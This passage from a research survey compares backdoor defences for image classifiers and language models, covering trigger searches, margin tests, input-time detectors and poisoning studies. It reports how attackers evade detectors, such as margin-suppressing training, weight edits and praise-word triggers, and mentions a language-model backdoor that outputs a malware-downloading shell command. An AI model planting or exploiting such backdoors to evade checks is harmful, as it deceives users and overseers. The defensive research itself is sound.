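To remove the backdoor, the method retrains the network on clean images to label both $a(x)$ and $a(x) + s_t$ correctly, where $t$ is the flagged class. Iwahana and colleagues used 5% of the training data and compared the method with eight other defences. Two of the strongest, FT-SAM and SAU, retrain the network without first looking for the neurons responsible for the backdoor. Each cell shows the average attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

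| Dataset and network | No defence | Reconstructed shift | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.7 / 93.7 | 2.4 / 92.2 | 2.0 / 92.9 | 1.1 / 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.5 / 92.2 | 1.7 / 89.4 | 6.5 / 90.3 | 2.6 / 88.2 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.0 / 94.2 | 2.4 / 93.9 | 34.1 / 94.6 | 0.1 / 92.9 |

The reconstructed shift gave consistently good results but was not always the best. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its worst result was against the plain patch, which still succeeded 10.9% of the time. The method also assumes a single target class. If an attacker targeted several classes, the short shifts for those classes might no longer look like outliers.

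### Detecting triggered inputs in use

A defender who monitors a classifier in use doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger, because the attacker eventually submits an image that contains it. The defender perturbs each incoming image, or the network, and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

STRIP, described in the background section, mixes each incoming image with clean ones and uses the predicted probabilities to measure how much the prediction varies. It assumes that the trigger dominates everything else in the image.

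*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) needs only the predicted class. It multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, capping them at maximum brightness, and scores the image by the fraction of these settings at which the prediction stays the same. An image that keeps its class at four of the five scores 0.8. Clean images of some classes are naturally stable, so a second version uses a few clean images per class to correct the score. The test slowed classification by only about 5%.

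Pixel brightness has a limit, so a white sticker can't get any brighter and disappears once its surroundings turn white too. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) amplifies the network instead of the image. It multiplies by 1.5 the weights of the last few batch normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network. The method amplifies more layers until the network misclassifies over 60% of the clean images, then builds five versions of the network, each with one more amplified layer than the last. If the original prediction keeps an average probability above 0.9 across the five versions, the method flags the image.

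Hou and colleagues compared the three tests on CIFAR-10. Each score is the probability that a random triggered image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Patch | Blended | Input-dependent | Warped | Hidden pattern that differs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
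| IBD-PSC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

STRIP fails on triggers that an overlaid image probably damages as much as it damages the ordinary features. SCALE-UP's results depend on the set-up, since Guo and colleagues measured 0.93 for their corrected version on warped triggers. None of these tests repairs the network, and someone has to keep running them for as long as it is in use.

### Why a stable prediction points to a large margin

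The connection with margins is simple. Suppose that a disturbance turns $x$ into $x'$ and lowers the margin of the predicted class $c$ by at most $B$. Then

$$m_c(x') \geq m_c(x) - B,$$

and the prediction cannot change if $m_c(x)$ is greater than $B$. With $B = 8$, a triggered image with a margin of 12 keeps at least 4, while a clean image with a margin of 3 may end up at −5.

If STRIP averages two images and the classifier is linear, the margin of class $c$ on the mixture is at least the average of its margins on the two images. So if a triggered image has a target-class margin of 12, the classifier still assigns the target class to its mixture with any clean image on which that class trails by less than 12.

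Trigger inversion uses a related signal. Suppose the target class's score minus the source class's score is $w^\top x$, and this difference is $-4$ for a clean image. The shortest perturbation that raises it to zero has length $4/\|w\|$, and the largest difference among all inputs of length 10 is $10\|w\|$. If $\|w\|$ rises from 2 to 8, the perturbation shrinks from 2 to 0.5 and the largest difference grows from 20 to 80. PT-RED's statistic, one divided by the perturbation length, therefore grows in proportion to $\|w\|$, as does the maximum margin.

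There is some evidence for the link in deep networks. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored network to classify amplified triggered images correctly, which defeated SCALE-UP and lowered its score to 0.47. Slight random noise then made the trigger fail much more often, though it hardly affected an ordinary backdoor. Removing the trigger's stability under amplification therefore also made it less robust to noise, as one would expect if both came from a large margin.

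Both papers also prove theorems. Guo and colleagues show, for a simplified kernel model, that amplified triggered images keep the target class as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, and they interpret this as overfitting to the trigger. Real attacks poison far fewer images, but the effect does not require heavy poisoning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the test still scored above 0.95 on successful triggered images at a poisoning rate of 0.4%.

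Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how features are distributed, that a backdoored network predicts the target class for any input once its features are large enough. This is close to MM-BD's premise that the target class dominates at extreme inputs. The result also implies that clean images of the target class should be as stable as triggered ones, but this held only for some attacks. IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 0.2% of the target class's clean images under a patch attack, 18.3% under a blended attack and 69.2% under a warped one. Under the warped attack, it was largely detecting the target class rather than the trigger.

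How stable a prediction is also depends on the disturbance. Doubling every logit doubles the margins but changes no predicted class, so it cannot affect SCALE-UP, though it can affect IBD-PSC, which relies on probabilities. MMDF clips the activations that produce a large margin, which changes the network's outputs more for triggered images than for clean ones.

### Natural triggers, clean images and cost

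Neural Cleanse in effect looks for the smallest patch that fools the network on nearly every image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) observes that this can reveal a backdoor only if such patches are large in clean networks. Tao and colleagues' natural triggers show that clean networks can have small ones too. One was about 22 by 22 pixels, slightly smaller than the 24 by 24 pixel trigger planted in Wang, Yao and colleagues' PubFig network, on images of the same size.

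Natural triggers may also explain some of the false alarms in Neural Cleanse's tests, where it flagged 23 untouched classes in the YouTube Face network along with the real target. Wang, Yao and colleagues reply that these classes are unusually vulnerable, and that retraining the network to resist their triggers reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. This is useful to someone who wants a safer model, but it doesn't establish whether a supplier tampered with the model, because a reconstructed pattern shows only that the network has a weakness, not where the weakness came from.

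Most of these methods need clean images as well as the model. Neural Cleanse and *UNICORN* (2023) require correctly labelled ones. The experiments with BTI-DBF and the reconstructed shift used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and IBD-PSC used 100 images. Only the basic version of SCALE-UP works without clean images, as MM-BD does.

A method that searches for a trigger one class at a time takes longer as the number of classes grows. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube Face network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. Stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours. A full analysis of the larger Trojan face networks could take 17 days. A backdoor that works on only one source class takes much longer to find, because the search has to cover pairs of classes. At 14.6 seconds per pair, the 1.6 million pairs in the YouTube Face network would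 take about nine months.

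## How the two kinds of defence compare on the same attacks

Trigger searches are usually slower than margin tests and need clean images. Tests of both on the same networks have given mixed results on whether trigger searches find more backdoors. When Wang and colleagues introduced MM-BD, a margin test, they found that it detected backdoors better than trigger searches did. In a larger test by other researchers, it did worse.

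### The comparison by MM-BD's developers

Wang and colleagues trained 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks and 30 networks for each of ten attacks. The attacks combined five triggers with two choices of source class, either a single class or all nine classes other than the target. Each attack used between 500 and 2,000 poisoned images, enough for an average attack success rate above 90%. A detector succeeded only if it flagged the network and named the right target class.

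The table compares MM-BD with Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patches, and PT-RED, which searches for faint additive patterns. The last column shows PT-RED combined with ABS, which looks for individual neurons that push the output strongly towards one class. The combination flags a network if either method does. Each cell in the trigger rows gives the percentage of networks caught when the attack uses one source class, then when it uses nine.

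| | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | PT-RED or ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 87 / 90 | 67 / 100 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 100 |
| Single pixel | 83 / 100 | 57 / 37 | 93 / 100 | 93 / 100 |
| Noise patch (BadNets) | 90 / 100 | 93 / 97 | 23 / 13 | 57 / 97 |
| One-colour patch | 77 / 100 | 90 / 77 | 17 / 23 | 77 / 57 |
| Blended patch | 87 / 100 | 37 / 33 | 47 / 63 | 87 / 97 |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 13 | 43 | 23 | 33 |
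| Clean images per class | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Seconds per network | 27 | 308 | 343 | 393 |

MM-BD caught between 77% and 100% of the networks, whatever the trigger. PT-RED caught at least 93% of the networks with additive triggers (the chessboard and the single pixel), but only 13% to 23% of those with a BadNets patch. An additive pattern imitates a patch poorly because turning a pixel mid-grey means brightening it in a dark image and darkening it in a bright one, and no single additive pattern does both.

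Neural Cleanse had the reverse weakness. It detected at least 93% of the BadNets patches but only 37% to 57% of the single-pixel triggers. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between the trigger a method assumes and the one the attacker used. That can't be the whole explanation, because Neural Cleanse detected every network with a chessboard trigger and nine source classes.

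Combining PT-RED with ABS raised the average detection rate to 86%, close to MM-BD's 91%, but the combination falsely flagged a third of the clean networks.

For every trigger, MM-BD did worse with one source class (85% on average) than with nine (98%). This fits the linear derivation, in which the bound covers the target class's full margin only if the attacker has poisoned images from every other class.

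Wang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. They chose the thresholds that best suited the rival methods and kept MM-BD's fixed at 0.05, which favoured the rivals. But they also chose the triggers and the number of clean images, and Neural Cleanse had only one image per class on the three larger datasets. The main comparison also omits the chessboard attack on CIFAR-100, which MM-BD detected in six of ten networks according to the paper's appendix.

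Thirty networks are too few to estimate rates precisely. MM-BD's false alarm rate of 13% in the table is four networks out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Wang and colleagues report a rate of 11.3% over all their CIFAR-10 networks at the standard threshold.

The difference in speed is clearer. MM-BD took 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 network, and Neural Cleanse took 308 seconds on the same graphics card. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, MM-BD took about eight minutes and Neural Cleanse about three hours.

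### How detection depends on the strength of the attack

All ten attacks in that comparison were strong. Wang and colleagues also tested a clean-label attack at four poisoning rates, with ten networks for each. The rates must be fractions of the target class, though they don't say so, because a clean-label attack alters only images in that class, which makes up only a tenth of CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success | Networks MM-BD caught | Attack success after clipping (MM-BM) |
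|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 | 1.7% |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 | 1.7% |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 | 1.6% |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 | 1.8% |

The misses in the first row matter little because the trigger hardly works there. The second row is more worrying because the trigger works two times in three and MM-BD missed four of the ten networks. Clipping worked equally well at every strength and lowered clean accuracy by about two to three percentage points. Clipping every network, whether or not a detector has flagged it, therefore protects the defender when the margin test fails.

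Detectors can miss a backdoor even when the attack succeeds. On networks backdoored with the highly successful clean-label attack in *Checkerboard*, MM-BD found no backdoor (p-value 0.99), and the trigger search BTI-DBF failed to identify a target class.

For triggers with no fixed pattern of pixels, MM-BD's advantage depends on which trigger search it is compared with. MM-BD, Wang and colleagues' detector, caught eight of ten networks with an input-dependent trigger and all ten with a warped one. Neural Cleanse mostly fails on both, but BTI-DBF identified the right target class every time in Xu and colleagues' test. MM-BD has therefore largely lost its early advantage on such triggers when defenders have clean images, although Xu and colleagues' test provides no false alarm rate to compare with MM-BD's.

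### Attacks on every class at once

An all-to-all attack makes every class a target, so MM-BD has no normal margins to compare the largest one with. Suppose the ten classes of a clean network have maximum margins between 20 and 30, and an all-to-all attack raises them to between 50 and 60. A margin of 60 would be an outlier among the clean network's margins, but not among the attacked network's.

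Neural Cleanse has the same difficulty when most classes have an unusually small patch. Yang and colleagues point out that most post-training detectors depend on one class standing out, whether they measure margins, patches or perturbations. Their own detector searches only at right angles to a class's clean images. They added this restriction to Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and MM-BD, but the tests still depend on finding an outlier.

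A defender can avoid this problem by comparing one network with another. Wang and colleagues measured the maximum margins in ten networks with all-to-all backdoors and ten clean ones, all trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the threshold for calling a margin abnormal, and the detection rate averaged about 99% over all thresholds that wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the clean margins. The attack had thus enlarged the margins of nearly all the classes, as the overfitting account predicts, even though no class stood out within its own network.

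This solution requires clean networks for the same task, which a post-training defender usually lacks. These networks must also have been trained similarly to the network being tested, because raw margins depend on the training settings.

### Tests by other researchers

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with seven existing ones on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. The networks covered 12 architectures and ten attacks, most of them with success rates above 90%. The table gives the percentage of backdoored networks caught, then the percentage of clean networks wrongly flagged. FeatureRE is the trigger search that works on a network's internal features.

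| Dataset | Backdoored and clean networks | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 and 22 | 60 / 23 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 180 and 66 | 33 / 29 | 53 / 18 | 27 / 14 |
| GTSRB | 720 and 78 | 41 / 18 | 54 / 13 | 37 / 14 |
| TinyImageNet | 280 and 44 | 34 / 16 | 70 / 16 | 69 / 16 |

Overall, MM-BD detected 38.7% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 21.4% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse detected 45.3% overall, with 13.8% false alarms, but their figures for the four datasets imply a detection rate of 58.3%. Neural Cleanse did better than MM-BD by either figure. The comparison may favour Neural Cleanse, because Yu and colleagues saved time on GTSRB and TinyImageNet by running the trigger searches only for the suspected target class. They say this hardly affected accuracy, and Neural Cleanse also did better on CIFAR-10,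 where the searches covered every class.

The test confirmed MM-BD's advantage in speed. It took 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 network, while Neural Cleanse took 383.

The large drop from Wang and colleagues' 91% seems to have several causes. Yu and colleagues used more attacks, including several without a fixed pattern of pixels. Detection also depends on the network's architecture. In their tests of eight patches on four CIFAR-10 target classes, MM-BD caught 28 of 32 EfficientNet networks but only two of 32 GoogLeNet networks.

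Neither cause explains the result for ResNet-18. MM-BD detected 25% of Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, whereas Wang and colleagues had detected every ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch and nine source classes. Too little poison probably doesn't explain the lower rate, because Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and Wang and colleagues only about 1%. The two groups also used different optimisers and training lengths, both of which can change margin size, but nobody has tested whether these differences explain the gap.

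Yu and colleagues' analysis of the last layer suggests why the signal might vary. Let $a(x)$ be the features entering that layer for a clean image, and $v$ the change the trigger causes in them. The target class's lead over class $j$ on the triggered image is

$$(w_t - w_j)^\top (a(x) + v) + (b_t - b_j),$$

where $w$ is a class's weights and $b$ its bias, a constant added to its logit. Training can make this lead positive by lengthening $w_t$, by turning $w_t$ towards $v$, or by raising $b_t$. These changes affect the maximum margin differently. Raising the bias by 2 adds exactly 2 to the target class's maximum margin, whereas doubling the length of $w_t$ might nearly double it. In the networks that Yu and colleagues examined, some backdoors clearly raised the target class's weights, while another mainly raised its bias.

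Their own detector therefore combines up to 62 measurements of the last layer. It caught 97.2% of the backdoored networks with a false alarm rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per network. But they chose the measurements using 864 other backdoored networks and 160 clean ones, trained on the same datasets, while for the rival methods they adjusted only the thresholds and other settings. MM-BD was designed to work without this kind of reference material.

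*ArcGen* (2025) introduces another rival detector and also reports that MM-BD's performance depends on the architecture. For BadNets attacks on ImageNet classifiers, MM-BD scored between 0.47 and 0.94 across architectures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while the new detector scored between 0.80 and 0.94. All of these comparisons were made by researchers introducing a detector, and the new detector did best each time. The dependence on architecture is more credible than the rankings because two groups found it separately.

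### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who controls training can keep the target class's maximum margin within the normal range. Wang and colleagues found that this took extra computing time and reduced clean accuracy and attack success, but MM-BD no longer flagged the network. Clipping with MM-BM still lowered the attack success rate to an average of 2.3% in the first group of such networks, which kept an average clean accuracy of 85.8%.

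An outlying maximum margin and unusually large activations don't always occur together, although the overfitting account links them. These backdoors worked without an outlying maximum margin, so a backdoor doesn't require one. But they failed once MM-BM limited the neurons' outputs, which suggests that they still relied on unusually large activations. The chessboard trigger shows the opposite pattern, with an outlying margin and nearly normal activations.

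Attackers can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished network. Yu and colleagues tested MM-BD on 32 ResNet-18 networks backdoored by one such attack, and it detected none. It detected 17 of 40 networks whose backdoors changed only a few bits of the stored weights. The first result is compatible with the overfitting account, because a network that never trained on a repeated trigger cannot have overfitted to it. It also means that defenders cannot treat a normal margin as evidence that a supplier left the weights alone.

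Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in a restricted class of networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even with access to every weight. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output.

### Traces in images, features and weights

Backdoors don't all leave the same kind of trace, so one good detector may not be enough. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in ten attacks on four image datasets. They measured how much the trigger changes the image, how far triggered images lie from clean ones in the network's features, and how strongly the backdoor is concentrated in particular parts of the network.

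No attack left the smallest trace in all three places. Even the most balanced one ranked only around the 42nd percentile in the place where it was most visible. Tajalli and colleagues also calculated how closely the different measures' rankings of the attacks matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Measures of the image had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other but −0.28 with measures of the weights, so attacks with fainter triggers tended to leave slightly stronger traces in the weights.

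This is a reason to combine defences that inspect different things, and the results for ten defences also support doing so. Methods that reconstruct a trigger in the image did best when the trace in the image was large, and repairs that prune or adjust neurons did best when the backdoor was concentrated in a few of them. The ten included Neural Cleanse but not MM-BD, so the results don't establish which traces occur with an outlying margin.

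Tajalli and colleagues warn that failed attacks can look stealthy, because triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network when the trigger rarely works. They repeated the analysis without the 25 of 76 cases in which attack success was below 80%, and in each place the attack with the smallest trace was the same as before.

The rankings by traces in the features were similar in two convolutional networks but less so in a vision transformer, partly because several attacks had failed on the transformer.

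### Which defence suits which defender

Someone who has downloaded one classifier and has no clean images can run MM-BD or inspect the weights. An alarm from MM-BD is a good reason to use another classifier if one is available. If MM-BD raises no alarm, that is weak evidence that the classifier has no backdoor, particularly if nobody has tested the method on that architecture.

A defender who has to keep using the network and has 20 to 50 clean images per class can clip the network's activations without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. MM-BM is fast and works well against patches, while MMAC is the better choice against faint patterns across the whole image. Either method slightly lowers accuracy.

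An investigator who must explain what is wrong with a network needs a trigger search. Neural Cleanse suits small patches, and BTI-DBF covers more types of trigger.

Running time and base rates matter when a platform hosts thousands of models. Suppose it holds 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, of which 100 have backdoors. At Wang and colleagues' speeds, one graphics card would take about 36 days to check them all with Neural Cleanse and three days with MM-BD. At Wang and colleagues' detection rate of 91.3% and false alarm rate of 11.3%, MM-BD would flag 91 backdoored networks and about 1,120 clean ones, so only one flagged network in 13 would have a backdoor. Checking the flagged networks with Neural Cleanse would take another four days. At Yu and colleagues' rates, MM-BD would find only 39 of the 100 backdoored networks and raise more than 2,100 false alarms.

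Such a platform can also compare similar models, which a single user can't do. Yu and colleagues tested this by mixing a few backdoored networks with many clean ones of the same architecture and dataset, and looking for networks whose last layers differed from the rest. With three backdoored networks in each group, their method found 51 of the 54 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. The method would be less useful if most of the models came from the same attacker.

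An operator who sees the inputs can add a test, such as MMDF or IBD-PSC, for triggered images. This helps when an attacker has hidden the backdoor from tests of the model itself.

### A benchmark that could settle the dispute

Published results are a poor basis for ranking the two approaches. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about a fifth of the papers used full ImageNet. Few papers tested clean-label attacks, hardly any tested attackers who knew the defence, and most left out running times. Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, architecture and attack.

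*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes two larger public tests: the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, which used attacks designed to evade detection, and TrojAI, which has produced more than 16 challenges. A detector can do well in such competitions by learning patterns specific to how the test networks were made. Reese and colleagues include this kind of overfitting by detectors in their analysis of TrojAI.

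A benchmark for comparing margin tests with trigger searches would need a hidden test set with attacks and architectures that the detectors' developers haven't seen. It should vary the optimiser and the length of training, since these might explain why two groups got such different results for MM-BD on ResNet-18. Attack success rates should range from low to nearly 100%. The clean networks should include some with imbalanced classes and some with natural triggers, which are the most likely sources of false alarms. Each setting should have several hundred clean networks. With 400 instead of 30, an observed false alarm rate of 13% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

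To test whether a large margin is part of what makes a backdoor work, the organisers would need more than a ranking of detectors. They would have to record the maximum margin of every class, the size of the smallest trigger and the attack success rate before and after each repair. If the large margin is part of the mechanism, repairs that lower it should also weaken the trigger across architectures. If it is only a side effect, some repairs should remove the unusually large margin but leave the trigger working, or disable the trigger but leave the margin large.

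The set should also contain clean networks that rely on a uniform but genuine feature, like the van badge in the earlier example, to test whether MM-BD flags them as often as backdoored networks. A trigger search would probably flag them too, because pasting the badge onto other vans would change their class.

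## Whether these accounts hold for language models

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. MM-BD changes pixels a little at a time, following the slope of the margin, but a search can't change one token into another in small steps because there are no tokens in between. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a defender would have to test more than three quadrillion phrases to cover every three-token combination.

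Ordinary words can also favour a class very strongly. Adding "magnificent" to a hostile film review pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" even if the classifier has no backdoor. A model that generates free text has no small, fixed set of classes. It chooses each token from the whole vocabulary and can word a harmful answer in many ways, so a defender cannot compute one maximum margin per class and look for an outlier.

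### Why the plain margin fails on text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, avoid the last problem by testing language models that act as classifiers and answer with a single token, such as "positive". Two of MM-BD's developers took part in this work. For a candidate phrase $z$ and a class $t$, they measure the average margin

$$\frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{s \neq t}\sum_{x \in D_s}\big[p_t(x, z) - p_s(x, z)\big],$$

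where $D_s$ contains clean examples of class $s$, $D_{-t}$ contains those of every class except $t$, and $p_t(x,z)$ is the probability of the answer $t$ when $z$ follows the text $x$ and the instruction. They record this margin with a minus sign, so the most extreme possible score is −1. Unlike MM-BD's margin, it compares probabilities instead of logits and starts from real texts.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the language model Flan-T5-small on film reviews. For one copy, they poisoned 0.5% of the training data by adding "Tell me seriously." to negative reviews and labelling them positive. The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92% for the clean copy. They then searched for the three-token phrases with the most extreme scores.

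| Model | Top phrase for "positive" | Score | Top phrase for "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | rolls deeply eficient | −0.9990 | bored Translat bland | −0.9874 |
| Clean | infectious thoroughly incontournable | −0.9967 | mess avoid waste | −0.9836 |

The two models look almost the same, and the gap between the classes is even slightly larger in the clean model (0.0131) than in the backdoored one (0.0116). The real trigger scored −0.9883 and ranked only 1,892nd, behind many strings of praise. Among single tokens, "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000.

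Probabilities hide some of the difference because they level off near 1. If every review had the average margin, the top "positive" phrases would have logit margins of about 7.6 in the backdoored model and 6.4 in the clean one. The real trigger would have a margin of about 5.1, which is smaller than that of ordinary praise in the clean model. This example therefore contradicts the overfitting account's prediction that the target class has by far the largest margin, even though the backdoor works perfectly.

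### Searching away from a class's natural features

Li, Yang and colleagues replace the plain margin with a version of the class-subspace method, which for images searches at right angles to a class's own clean examples. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal features for a text $x$ at a chosen middle layer. The penalty for a phrase is the average, over clean texts $x$ of other classes and $x'$ of class $t$, of

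$$\cos\big(\phi(x, z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big).$$

The first difference is the shift in features that the phrase causes. The second points from, say, a negative review to a genuinely positive one. Praise shifts the features in roughly that direction, so it has a high penalty. For the real trigger, the similarity between the two differences was most often slightly negative.

The search minimises the negative margin plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. With $\lambda = 50$, the token "Effective", which had the most extreme plain score for "positive", gets $0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 = 16.6$, while "seriously" gets $0.798 + 50 \times 0.100 = 5.8$. This moves "seriously" from 830th place to second. At this setting, the penalty largely decides which phrases the search selects, but the final test uses only their margins:

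1. For each class, score every token and keep the best 20.
2. Add another token to each of these, try every order, and keep the best 20 phrases. Repeat until the score improves by less than 5%.
3. Average the margins of the best five phrases for each class.
4. With five or more classes, apply MM-BD's p-value test. With fewer, report a backdoor if the largest average exceeds 0.9.

A faster version uses gradient descent on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The embeddings it finds may not match real tokens, so it detects backdoors but doesn't reveal the trigger. The defender chooses the layer and $\lambda$ by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and keeping the settings that best detect it.

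Li, Yang and colleagues tested four models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on short film reviews (two classes) and questions (seven topics). The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". The table adds up their results, counting a detection only if the method named the right target class. PICCOLO is an earlier detector that also searches over embeddings.

| Method | Reviews: backdoored models caught | Reviews: clean models flagged | Topics: backdoored models caught | Topics: clean models flagged |
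|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain margin | 14 of 280 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 200 | 40 of 40 |
| With penalty, searching tokens | 259 of 280 | 3 of 40 | 189 of 200 | 2 of 40 |
| With penalty, searching embeddings | 239 of 280 | 4 of 40 | 173 of 200 | 6 of 40 |
| PICCOLO | 195 of 280 | 6 of 40 | 44 of 200 | 2 of 40 |

The plain margin did worse than choosing a class at random. The attacker's target was always "positive" for reviews and "politics" for topics, so another class probably had larger natural margins nearly every time. If the attacker had targeted that class, the plain margin might have scored much better. The 0.9 threshold also contributed to its false alarms on reviews, because ordinary praise can exceed that threshold in a clean model.

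The token search recovered 92% of the tokens in "Tell me seriously", while the plain margin recovered at most half of them in any setting. But the token search took about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the embedding search.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by building the trigger from words that already favour the target class. The token search still caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but neither version caught any with "fabulous magnificent". That attack was less precise, however, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the innocuous trigger. An existing filter that removes out-of-place words also stripped "fabulous magnificent" from the input, though it misses "Tell me seriously".

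These results support a weaker form of the margin account, in which the target class stands out only when the search excludes its natural features. The feature-learning view predicts this equally well, since a trigger the model learned as a separate feature would remain after the search excludes the natural ones.

### Unusually confident output after a trigger

For a model that generates open-ended text, the nearest parallel to a large margin is unusually high confidence in each successive token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfGuard* that backdoored models produce the attacker's text with very high and steady confidence, a pattern they call "sequence lock". In normal text, confidence drops at points where several continuations are plausible.

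They attribute the pattern to overfitting. In one of their examples, an attacker poisons 1,000 of 10,000 training examples with the same target text. Over three passes through the data, the model trains on the target text 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' detector flags an output when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. A probability of 0.99 means that the chosen token's logit exceeds every other token's by at least 4.6. That margin is unremarkable for a single token, but a long unbroken run of such tokens is suspicious. In the main tests, the target text was a shell command that downloads and runs a malicious program. The researchers report that the detector caught nearly all triggered outputs in most settings, with few false alarms.

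The clearest support for the overfitting view in language models concerns repetition of the attacker's output, whereas MM-BD's account concerns repetition of the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would produce different text each time, so the model would have no fixed sequence to repeat with high confidence. A clean model reciting a familiar passage, such as a software licence, might also assign high probability to a long run of tokens.

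According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft researchers found a similar signal, in which a trigger sharply reduces the randomness of a poisoned model's output. Other backdoors should have the opposite effect. In the experiments on poison counts described below, the attacker trains models to write random tokens after the trigger, so a model that learns this well has to spread its probability over many tokens. Such a backdoor can work without the model having high confidence in any particular output.

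### Poison counts and memorisation

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

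The capacity view partly explains this result, because the number of poisoned examples in Manoj and Blum's Theorem 9 does not depend on the amount of clean data. That number does grow with the flexibility of the model, yet the larger models here needed no more poisoned examples than the smaller ones. This does not contradict the theorem, which only gives a sufficient number, but capacity alone does not explain why the number stays constant.

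The random text differed from document to document, and the trigger worked on 300 new prompts, so the models had learned a rule that links the trigger to gibberish rather than simply storing the poisoned documents. In *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models with harmless built-in triggers, each poisoned sample appeared only once in training, and the triggers still worked reliably. The trigger therefore has to recur in the training data, but no particular document has to be repeated. Both findings favour the feature-learning view over the memorisation of individual examples.

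Backdoored language models still tend to memorise poisoned examples and can leak them when prompted. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner based on this finding. The scanner looks for recurring phrases in the leaked text and ranks them by how much they change the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

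The scanner depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. Memorised examples are thus useful for finding some triggers, but a backdoor can work even if the model rarely or never leaks such examples.

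Whether a backdoor resembles memorisation may also depend on its output. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into each of several models. Some changed the language, mood or capitalisation of the text, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time, using examples in which ordinary text followed that trigger.

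In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or a capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But the fixed-sentence backdoors kept working almost perfectly when the researchers unlearned any of the others. One interpretation is that backdoors that change a general behaviour share parts of the network, while those that produce a fixed sentence rely more on memorised text. The two kinds are not fully separate, because unlearning a fixed sentence weakened some of the other backdoors.

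### Circuits that carry the trigger

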